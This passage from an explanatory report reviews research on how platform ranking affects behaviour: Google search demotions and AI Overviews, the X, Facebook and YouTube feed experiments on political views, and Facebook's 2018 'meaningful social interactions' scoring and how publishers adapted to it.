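| Box appears and first result moves to second place | Those with a shopping box | 53% |
| Box and adverts appear and first result moves to second place | Those with a shopping box | 66% |

The first row has a range because the paper's summary reports a 42% drop, while its detailed results show the share of clicks falling from 43% to 24%, a relative drop of 44%. The Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place demotion in the United Kingdom.

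The extension could hide parts of a page but not add any, so the researchers estimated the effect of boxes and adverts by comparing pages that showed them with pages where it had hidden them. Shopping boxes appeared in only 3.2% of the recorded searches, so the 66% figure doesn't describe search in general, although shopping searches are the ones that mattered in the Google case.

On Bing, the researchers tested only swapping the first two results. The effect looked even larger than on Google, perhaps because Bing put more adverts and special features between the ordinary results. But participants made only about 600 searches on Bing, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues urge caution about the result. The sample is too small to show which search engine had more influence over each user, though nothing in it suggests that Bing, the smaller service, had less.

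The researchers contacted participants personally or by email, so the sample doesn't represent all searchers. They also deliberately kept the changes mild. A Bing experiment in the Commission's investigation had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality. Google's real demotions often moved rivals down several places, which could have reduced their clicks more than the swaps did.

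### Multiplying share by effect

A search engine can redirect only the visits that pass through it. To estimate Google's power over a rival price-comparison site, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues multiplied the effect on clicks by the fraction of the site's visits affected. They assumed that 80% of referrals to the site come from Google, and that the site is among the top two results for 70% of those. They reduced the 66% loss for first place by a fifth to allow for a smaller effect in second place. The right-hand column below repeats the calculation for an invented search engine with a 5% share.

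| | Google | Invented engine |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the site's referrals that come from the engine | 80% | 5% |
| Share of those in which the site is among the top two results | 70% | 70% |
| Average loss of clicks | 0.8 × 66% = 53% | 53% |
| Share of the site's referrals that the engine can redirect | 30% | 1.8% |

The 80% is realistic for this case because, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the Commission found that Google search supplied up to 82% of traffic to price-comparison services in the European Economic Area in 2012. The 70% is only an assumption. The 66% includes the effect of adverts, which were not part of the conduct the Commission objected to. Replacing the 66% with the 53% loss for a box and a demotion gives 24%, and using the 44% loss for a demotion alone gives 20%.

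Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conclude that a firm needs both a large share and strong control over each user's clicks to have much power. The invented engine controls its own users' clicks as strongly as Google does but can redirect little of the site's traffic. An engine with Google's 80% share would be just as weak if its demotions reduced a site's clicks by only 3.3%, since 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.033 is also about 1.8%.

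This is the clearest case for the view that the share of attention a system mediates drives distortion. If two engines had equally good models and the same effect per exposure, one could still redirect 16 times as much of a site's traffic as the other. But the calculation assumes that the effect per exposure is the same at every share, so it can't settle the part of the question that researchers dispute, which is whether each exposure becomes more influential as an engine grows.

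### What the calculation leaves out

The lower bound on performative power depends on the assumption that one person's results don't affect what another person clicks. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner expect this to hold over short periods, because searchers don't usually see each other's clicks. Over longer periods, an engine that learns from clicks can create a feedback loop in which one person's clicks change another's results, as the popularity rankings in simulated shops and Music Lab did.

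The experiment couldn't start such a loop, because 85 people contribute almost nothing to Google's data, but its results suggest how one might sustain itself. Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. In performative prediction terms, each ranking was therefore close to "performatively stable", meaning that it looked like the best choice on the data it produced. Relevance still mattered, since Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than other results did when the extension moved them there.

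The experiment also doesn't show whether people's preferences changed, because it measured only clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that if stable preferences alone determined clicks, rearranging the page would have no effect. But rearranging it can change clicks without changing preferences, because people have limited time to compare results, notice some positions more than others, and may trust the engine to put the best result first. A shopper who clicks on a different price-comparison site may not care which one they use, in which case most of the harm falls on the demoted site. Hardt and colleagues likewise treat power and harm as separate, and say that a claim of harm needs further argument.

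### Can a better search engine earn a larger share?

The calculation treats share and effect per exposure as independent, but quality could influence both. A better engine might attract more users and give them more reason to trust whatever it puts first. Position might also matter less on a better engine, if the best result is so much better than the next that people look for it further down the page. The browser-extension experiment provides weak evidence for this second possibility. Demotion had a larger effect for searches with more candidate results, where the researchers suspect the top results were closer in relevance, but the comparison between searches wasn't randomised.

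*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the link from quality to share in a field experiment with 2,354 desktop users, 96% of whom searched mostly on Google. When the researchers asked one group of Google users to choose a default search engine and helped them set it up, only 1.2% switched to Bing. In another group, 58% of Google users accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks. When they then chose again without payment, 33% of those who had switched kept Bing. Two-thirds of the people who kept it said it was better than they had expected.

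The researchers used these results to model the market. If nobody faced switching costs, forgot to switch or misjudged quality, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24%, and Google would keep the other 76%. On this estimate, Google has most of its share because people prefer it, and the rest because of habit, inattention and unfamiliarity with Bing.

Lowering the quality of Bing's results had little detectable effect on its share. For some of the people paid to try Bing, the browser extension reversed the order of the ordinary results on every page. They rated Bing's quality significantly lower, but its share fell by 3.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance, though the data are also consistent with a fall of up to nine points. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users are persistently inattentive and would stay with their current search engine even if they strongly preferred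 the other.

This helps explain why search doesn't behave like the two-firm model in which competition eliminates power. In that model, users leave as soon as a rival offers them something better. If many of them stay, a dominant engine can demote a website without losing much of its own audience.

A larger market share could in turn improve a search engine's quality, since more users generate more data to learn from. Using Bing's internal records, Allcott and colleagues estimated that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. Such a small gain would barely affect market shares, so this feedback loop appears weak, although the researchers call the analysis speculative. Three of the five researchers had previously worked at Microsoft Research, part of the company that owns Bing, and a fourth had been a litigation consultant for Google.

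Better quality can therefore increase distortion indirectly, by raising an engine's share. If better results doubled the invented engine's share to 10%, it could redirect 3.7% of the site's referrals instead of 1.8%, even if each exposure had the same effect. Researchers who compared the engine before and after the improvement might attribute the increase to the better model itself, although all of it came through the engine's larger share.

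### AI summaries above the results

The browser-extension experiment ended in January 2024, before Google began placing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that as many as 68% of Google searches in the United States in early 2026 ended without a click to a public website. The experiment recorded only searches that led to a click, so it can't show how a change to the page affects whether people click at all.

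A newer experiment, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), used a browser extension to hide Google's AI summaries from a random group of users for two weeks. The extension moved the other results up to fill the gap. The study compared 374 people in this group with 396 who saw Google as usual. The experiment fits the definition of performative power, with the summary as the firm's action and clicks on outside websites as the outcome.

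| Searches | Unpaid clicks per search, summary shown | Unpaid clicks per search, summary hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google produced a summary | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Summary at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Summary lower on the page | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Google produced no summary | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Summaries reduced clicks to outside websites by 38%. The bottom row is a check on the method. The extension had nothing to hide in those searches, and the two groups clicked at about the same rate. The effect came almost entirely from summaries at the top of the page. But Google chose where to put them, so part of the difference between positions may come from the kinds of question that get a summary at the top.

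Google showed summaries for about 42% of searches. If the other 58% averaged the usual 0.63 clicks each, the summaries reduced clicks from Google to outside websites by about 16%. If Google showed summaries for 80% of searches and each had the same effect, the reduction would be about 30%. A firm can thus gain power over websites by using a feature more often, even if it gains no users and people respond to the feature as before. Agarwal and Sen make the same point about the spread of AI Overviews.

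People whose summaries disappeared were about as satisfied with their searches as everyone else. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen revised the reduction in clicks to 39.8% and reported that links inside the summaries accounted for only about 8% of all clicks. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), an observational study of a panel of users, similarly found that users clicked a cited source in only about 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

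Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to Google's AI Mode, a conversational version of search. Many participants dropped out or installed other extensions to avoid it. Those who stayed clicked through to websites even less, but they may have been unusually happy with AI answers, so the researchers treat this result as exploratory.

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) notes that people have to choose to use a chatbot, whereas Google places its AI summaries above the search results by default. Google's share of search therefore gives the summaries an audience that a new chatbot would have to attract. Chatbots may still be drawing people away from traditional search. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) cites research by Padilla and colleagues in which people made over 20% fewer traditional searches after they started using AI search. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* also found that AI search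 drew more of its material from websites Google owns, which raises the question of whether Google favors its own services, as in the Google Shopping case.

Measuring the effect per exposure is harder for a chatbot, because there may be no list of results to rearrange. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) points out that the model that answers a shopper's question also selects which products to mention and how to describe them. An experiment like the one on Google would have to vary both, then measure what people buy. The share-times-effect calculation would still apply, but the 44% loss from moving Google's first result down one place could not be used to estimate the effect of a recommendation in conversation.

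## X, Facebook and YouTube: do feeds change political views?

A feed's effect on political views is harder to measure than a search engine's effect on clicks, and the main experiments seem to disagree. On X, seven weeks of the algorithmic feed made some users' opinions more conservative. On Facebook and Instagram, switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Studies of YouTube suggest that viewers' own tastes matter more than recommendations. Part of the disagreement may come from whether an experiment switched the algorithm on or off, because switching it off may not undo the effects it has already had on users.

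### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. The "Following" feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic "For you" feed moved some of those posts up, hid others and added posts from accounts they didn't follow. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active users in the United States to one feed or the other for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the final survey. The researchers worked without X's cooperation and paid participants to stay on the assigned feed. About 85% said they had done so always or most of the time.

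Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the default algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. The study therefore contains two experiments, one that switched the algorithm on for people who had avoided it and one that switched it off for people who had used it.

| Feed before and during the experiment | Republican policy priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment | Follows a conservative account |
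|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological, stayed | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Chronological, switched to algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% | 11.7% |
| Algorithmic, stayed | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% | 9.8% |
| Algorithmic, switched to chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% | 10.0% |

The first column is an average score for how highly people prioritised issues that matter to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The other columns are percentages of people. The last column covers only the 2,387 participants whose lists of followed accounts the researchers could collect.

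Switching the algorithm on raised agreement with Republican priorities by 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7) and the belief that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable by 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2). Both estimates are imprecise. An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, enough to move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile.

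Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. The index moved only 0.02 standard deviations in the conservative direction. This half of the study had about three times as many participants, so it was more likely to detect an effect of a given size.

Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the other party compared with warmth towards one's own. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that party identity may take much longer than a few weeks to shift. But opinions about current events did change, so this experiment gives clearer evidence of a preference shift than those that recorded only clicks, plays or viewing.

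The researchers used a browser extension to capture the first 100 posts in each participant's algorithmic and chronological feeds. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts from political activists were 27% more common, while posts from news organisations were 58% less common. The average post in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

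The last figure suggests that the algorithm may have favoured conservative posts because they got more engagement. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), takes this view and sees the change in attitudes as a by-product of competition for attention. The experiment can't test this explanation because it compared X's whole algorithm with no algorithm, so the two feeds differed in their objective, their use of predictions and the accounts they drew on.

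Republicans and independents seem to account for nearly all of the effect, although the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. Democrats' opinions hardly changed, even though the algorithm increased the conservative share of the political posts they saw from 5.4% to 9.3%. For Republicans and independents, that share rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%.

### Accounts that people keep following

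Gauthier and colleagues attribute the different effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off to the accounts people followed while it was on. The algorithm showed people posts from accounts they didn't follow, and some began following those accounts, especially those of conservative activists. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so people continue to see them after the algorithm is switched off.

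The researchers checked this by looking at what people they had moved to the algorithmic feed would have seen if they had switched back to the chronological one. Posts from conservative accounts made up roughly 24% of these chronological feeds, compared with roughly 15% for people who had stayed on the chronological setting throughout. That is a difference of 9 percentage points, or a 60% increase. Among people who switched the algorithm off, the mix of followed accounts didn't change significantly.

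In the simulations of drifting preferences, the recommender had to keep showing an item to keep shifting the user's preferences. On X, by contrast, one decision to follow an account can affect what someone sees for years, whichever feed they use.

The opinions in the table fit this account too. After seven weeks, people new to the algorithm had about the same views as people who had been using it all along, and people who stopped using it kept their views. But the researchers did not randomly assign people's starting feeds, and those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have a degree and more likely to use X for news.

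The difference between switching on and switching off remained when the researchers reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics, but traits they didn't measure could still explain it. For example, someone who wants control over what they read might both choose the chronological feed and react more strongly to losing it.

Gauthier and colleagues switched the algorithm on or off at most once for each participant, so their evidence for persistence is stronger for the accounts people follow than for the opinions they hold. A more direct test would switch the algorithm on for people who had avoided it, and then off again. If their opinions stayed where the algorithm had moved them, persistence would be hard to dispute.

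### Facebook and Instagram without the algorithm

The largest earlier test, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), found no political effect. The researchers worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election. They moved a sample of consenting users from the default algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first.

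Guess and colleagues found that this led users to spend much less time on both platforms and to see more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. But their political attitudes and polarisation didn't detectably change, even after three months.

Other experiments from the same collaboration reduced how much people saw from like-minded sources, or removed reshared posts. These changes didn't affect political attitudes either, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, a Niskanen Center interview with Andrew Guess. *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* (Garcia, 2023) concluded that the results show the limits of trying to depolarise people by altering their feeds.

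The results from X and Meta don't conflict, because both studies found no effect from switching an algorithm off. Facebook's algorithm might never have influenced its users' politics. Or it might have influenced which pages and groups they followed, and they would have kept seeing posts from those pages and groups in the chronological feed. In either case, an experiment that switched the algorithm off would show no effect.

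Only an experiment that switches the algorithm on could separate the two explanations, and that would be hard to do on Facebook. The algorithm is the default there, so researchers would have trouble finding active users it hadn't already influenced.

Experiments that paid people to leave Facebook offer some indirect evidence. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. In another, from 2020, deactivation reduced participants' reported support for Trump at the polls, although the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. People who switch to a chronological feed still see posts from the accounts they follow, while people who leave the platform don't. The continued influence of those accounts would explain why only leaving has political effects. But deactivation also removes everything else on the platform and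 frees up time, so it is a much bigger change than switching feeds.

X and Facebook may also differ. X's users are unusually political, and its effects may depend on its owner's preferences. The experiment on X took place after Elon Musk bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content under its previous owners.

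### Bots that follow YouTube's recommendations

Critics have accused YouTube of leading viewers down "rabbit holes", in which each recommended video is more extreme than the last. Others argue that people who watch extreme videos go looking for them. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for this second view.

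The researchers started with the browsing records of 87,988 Americans and selected 125 viewing histories, most of them from heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four automated accounts first watched the same 60 videos the real person had watched, which gave YouTube the same information about all four. They then separated for another 60 videos:

- One continued with the videos the real person went on to watch.
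- One always clicked on the first recommendation in the sidebar.
- One clicked on a random recommendation in the sidebar.
- One clicked on a random recommendation on the homepage.

On average, the accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person did. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the people who watched the most far-right content. It didn't widen or narrow as the accounts watched more videos. Another test with far-left viewers gave similar results.

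In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to watching what a centrist watches. Within about 30 videos, the sidebar recommended the same kind of content a centrist would see. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after the accounts had watched 90.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also repeated their main analysis using each video's popularity instead of its partisanship. Following recommendations didn't consistently lead to more popular or less popular videos, so the researchers found no more evidence of popularity bias than of radicalisation.

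They conclude that viewers' preferences matter most. They also cite research on the shutdown of Parler, a right-wing social network, which found that its users got conspiratorial content elsewhere and that their total consumption of it barely changed. If demand is that strong, a platform's recommendations may affect where people watch something more than whether they watch it.

But the comparison doesn't show what people would watch on YouTube without recommendations. The real viewers had seen recommendations too and had probably clicked on some of them. Earlier recommendations may also have helped form the tastes that the study treats as the viewer's own, just as X's algorithm influenced which accounts people followed. The experiment is good evidence that the recommender doesn't keep pushing people towards extremes, but weaker evidence about how they came to like partisan videos.

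It also applies only to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm and said the changes had cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70%. If that claim is accurate, changing the ranking can greatly affect how much of this material people watch, even when many of them want it.

### Half an hour of slanted videos

The automated accounts could not show whether recommendations change people's opinions. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly in four experiments with 8,883 participants. The researchers built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

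In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. Some people got balanced recommendations, with two videos on the same side as the one they had just watched and two on the other. Others got three on the same side and one on the other. Liberals and conservatives always began with a video they were likely to agree with, while the researchers randomly assigned moderates to either side.

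The slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos among those liberals chose to watch by 6 percentage points, and lowered that share among conservatives by 12. Opinions mostly didn't change. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the only significant effects on opinion were in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives by 0.03 and one group of moderates by 0.05.

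One step on a five-point survey question is worth 0.25, so a shift of 0.04 is equivalent to 16% of people moving one step to the right on every question. Liu and colleagues could reliably detect effects of about 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment.

The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole idea directly by assigning people to fixed sequences of videos. Some sequences became more extreme and others stayed at the same level. Moderates moved slightly towards whichever side their videos took, but the increase in extremity had no detectable additional effect on opinions.

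These results make it unlikely that a short session of slanted recommendations radicalises many people. They are less informative about smaller changes over longer periods. The average session lasted 23 minutes, and a difference of 6 to 12 percentage points over four choices means that the slanted recommendations changed, on average, about half of one video choice per person or less.

The experiments might also have missed an effect as large as the one on X. If the opinion scale had a standard deviation of 0.25, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations would be 0.03 on the scale, about the smallest effect they could reliably detect. A shift of that size matters little for one person, but it could matter in a close election if millions of people moved the same way.

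### Engagement and what people say they want

None of the experiments so far isolates the ranking objective. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, came closer by comparing different ways to rank posts for the same people at the same time. In February 2023, for each of 806 users, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown first and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet without knowing which ranking had selected it.

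| Outcome | Twitter's engagement ranking compared with newest first, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other side in political tweets | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
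| Reader wants to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. The last row suggests that this wasn't because it chose political tweets they wanted to see. An algorithm can become very accurate at predicting clicks and replies while remaining poor at predicting what people would choose on reflection.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a different objective by pooling about 20 tweets per user and picking the ten that the user had most wanted to see. This selection was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. However, the improvement came almost entirely from dropping tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. The proportion of political tweets that attacked the other side stayed about the same, and readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly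 from those under Twitter's ranking.

Ranking a feed by what people say they want could therefore make it more pleasant but also more one-sided. Many tweets received the same rating, so the researchers also tried a version that broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility. This version greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

The simulated ranking had an unfair advantage because it used people's actual answers about the tweets it ranked. A real platform would have to predict those answers from the few surveys that people fill in. But it could also choose from millions of tweets, which might include civil posts from the other side that users would welcome. Such posts may have been rare in the study's pool, half of which came from Twitter's engagement ranking.

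### Moving hostile posts up or down

Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt after reading individual tweets, which doesn't show whether a different ranking would have a longer-lasting effect on their feelings. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this on X during the 2024 US election campaign (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). Like the Google experiment, theirs used a browser extension to rearrange pages without the company's help.

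When a participant opened the algorithmic feed, a language model scored the political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes. For seven days, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds the extension did not change.

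| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party, on a 100-degree scale | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

The researchers compare changes of this size to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. They measured the changes the day after the experiment ended, so it is unclear how long the changes lasted. Seeing more hostile posts made people angrier and sadder while they were using the feed, and seeing fewer made them less angry and sad, but neither effect was significant in the final survey.

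Participants saw about 158 posts a day, of which roughly 17 were hostile. One group saw about 15 fewer hostile posts a day, and the other saw about four more, which the researchers chose to match each participant's politics. The two groups' feelings still changed by similar amounts. The effect may therefore depend on which hostile posts people see as well as how many, though the confidence intervals are too wide to be sure.

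This experiment isolates the effect of the feed's objective better than a switch between algorithmic and chronological feeds. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts still got X's selection and ranking, with one added rule about content. The experiment also shows that feeds can change affective polarisation, which didn't change in the longer experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. Turning on X's algorithm changes many things about a feed at once, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed only how often people saw the kind of post most likely to affect their view of the other party.

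It is less certain that a platform could adopt such a rule without losing engagement. The changes had no statistically significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, but the study was small for measuring such effects. In the group that saw more hostile posts, for example, people reposted 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in the control group, and even a difference that large could be due to chance.

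### The limits of changing one feed at a time

All the field experiments changed what a small number of people saw while the rest of the platform stayed the same. About 21% of American adults, or roughly 55 million people, use X, according to a Pew Research Center figure cited by Science Media Centre Spain. The main X study included about one in 11,000 of them. Politicians deciding what to post and the participants' friends had no reason to act differently because of the experiment.

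These experiments therefore estimate the effect per exposure at the platform's existing size. Under strong assumptions, we can combine this effect with mediated share, as we did for Google. If X's algorithm moved 5.5% of its users to a different view of the Trump investigations, and 21% of adults used X, it would have moved about 1.2% of all adults. That figure is probably too high, because the 5.5% comes from active users who had previously avoided the algorithm, and occasional users would see less of what it promotes.

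As with Google, the calculation can't show whether each exposure becomes more persuasive as the audience grows. People might trust a view more if they also hear it from friends who use the same feed, or they might be harder to persuade if the same posts have already reached them through other people. To find out, researchers would have to vary the share of people in each community who use the algorithm, for example by switching it on for 20% of users in some towns and 80% in others.

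Some effects also reach both the treatment and control groups, so comparing the groups doesn't measure them. Belén Laspra, a philosopher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that journalists and politicians use X heavily and bring what they see there into newspapers and parliamentary debates. If X's algorithm changes which stories newspapers cover, it can also affect participants on the chronological feed, because they read those newspapers too.

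The same problem affects the posts themselves. Milli and colleagues note that an engagement-based algorithm can change what people write, and that those posts also appear in chronological feeds. Suppose the algorithm has led politicians to write angrier posts. A reader switched to the chronological feed sees those posts in a different order, but they are just as angry. If the reader's opinions stay the same, a researcher could conclude that the algorithm had no effect, even though it had made both feeds angrier.

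Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all research on YouTube, including their own, has a similar limit because it treats the supply of videos as fixed. Measuring how creators respond requires a change that affects enough of their audience to make producing different videos worthwhile.

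## Facebook's 2018 ranking change: how publishers and parties adapted

In January 2018, Facebook reorganised its News Feed ranking around "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) for all users. Publishers and political parties soon told the company that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts, and some said they were producing more of them as a result. Independent studies suggest that the mix of posts on Facebook changed, but they don't establish that the ranking made parties more negative.

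### What the ranking rewarded

Facebook had long favoured posts that its algorithms expected people to like, comment on or otherwise engage with. According to Fortune (2018), Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact. The feed would rank posts from friends and family higher and posts from publishers lower.

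The company also had a business reason. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported on internal documents that showed comments, likes and reshares declining through 2017. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The new system gave each interaction a number of points:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
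| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by an amount that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

This scoring could reward a post for provoking criticism and argument. A 2018 BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", got 16,000 comments and 13,000 shares, many from people who were criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant (30 points) and every share had no added text (5 points), the post earned 16,000 × 30 + 13,000 × 5 = 545,000 points before any multipliers. A post with only likes would have needed 545,000 of them to match it.

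Facebook had counted each emoji reaction as five likes since 2017, before the 2018 ranking change, according to Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. In public, the company had said only that reactions counted "slightly more" than likes, as The Next Web reported in *Facebook now ranks your ❤️’s above your ?’s* (2017). The company also said that all reactions counted equally, so "angry" earned no more than "love". Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised Merrill and Oremus's headline as misleading.

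The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. People spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users generally improved. But in surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined.

### What publishers and parties told Facebook

In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to a senior Facebook official that the most divisive posts were going viral while news videos and articles about self-care and animals did poorly. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

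In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that a Polish party's social media team believed the algorithm had led it to shift its posts from half negative to 80% negative. This is the most specific claim about political parties, but it is the party's own estimate, and the documents don't name the party, so outsiders can't check it by counting posts. Spanish parties told the researchers that they tried to avoid harsh attacks but used what worked. Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints, and some European parties said they had even changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

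Some of these people had an interest in blaming the algorithm. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party might prefer not to take responsibility for its own attacks. But the parties were also admitting something unflattering about themselves, and Facebook's data scientists shared their concern. Internal memos noted that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. That finding covers what people reshared, which may differ from what parties and publishers chose to write.

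Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that a ranking change wasn't the source of the world's divisions and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team working to limit the damage. Neither man disputed in his reply that publishers and parties had adapted.

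The company later changed several of the weights. Its data scientists had identified a problem with "downstream MSI", which raised a post's ranking if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Facebook reduced this boost for posts about civic and health topics in spring 2020, after tests showed that this limited false content. When staff proposed a wider change, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but not to launching it if it would materially reduce MSI. In August 2021, the company said it was expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts.

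Facebook eventually cut the angry reaction's points to zero, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. Internal research had linked posts that drew many angry reactions to misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook also cut the maximum multiplier for live video from 600 to 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. All these fixes changed the ranking objective, and none required a change in how accurately Facebook predicted people's responses.

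### Posts before and after the change

*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) tracks what public pages and groups posted before and after the change. The researchers listed the public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed, took a random tenth of them, and gathered their posts from 2012 to 2023. They used a language model to label about 187 million posts as political or non-political. They then forecast how the political share of posts would have developed without the 2018 change and compared the forecast with the actual share.

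The political share of posts was 15.5% higher than forecast in the first year and 22.1% higher by the fourth. These are relative increases, so a share of 18%, the average over the whole period, would rise to about 21% in the first year. The number of political posts barely differed from the forecast, so the number of other posts must have fallen. If 18 of every 100 posts were political, and those 18 came to make up 20.8% of the total, the total would drop to about 87 and non-political posts from 82 to about 69.

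Zaman and colleagues conclude that Facebook filtered non-political posts out of people's feeds. But their data cover everything the pages published, whether or not Facebook showed it to anyone, so a fall in non-political posts would mean pages were publishing fewer of them. This content shift differs from the one Peretti and the Polish party described, because pages could stop posting about hobbies and entertainment without their political posts becoming angrier. The study also had no control group, and its four-year window includes the pandemic and a presidential election, so the first-year figure is more reliable.

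Political posts could also have become angrier for reasons other than the ranking change. *Taking Sides on Facebook* (van Kessel, Hughes and Messing, 2018) found that opposition posts by Democratic members of Congress spiked after Donald Trump's election in 2016, and that angry reactions increased among followers of both parties' members. Hagey and Horwitz cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on public political pages in Spain, but that rise is measured from the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the ranking change. European parties' posts became more negative between the 2014 and 2019 European elections, but much besides Facebook's ranking changed in those five years.

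Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, found that readers' interactions with local Republican parties' posts rose well above those with local Democratic parties' posts near the end of 2018. The gap appeared only on Facebook, and its timing fits some reports about the algorithm, but it came many months after the January announcement. One of the researchers, quoted in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, acknowledged that they couldn't establish the cause without access to the algorithm.

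*Negativity vs. Incivility* (Kim, 2026), a study of 1,493 partisan American pages over 13 years, found that negative posts got more angry reactions but fewer likes and shares. Uncivil posts got more engagement of several kinds. This suggests that the 2018 points rewarded incivility more consistently than negativity. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) suggests that giving comments more weight could also have made news from the political extremes more visible, because such news attracts a disproportionate number of comments.

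### When it pays to adapt

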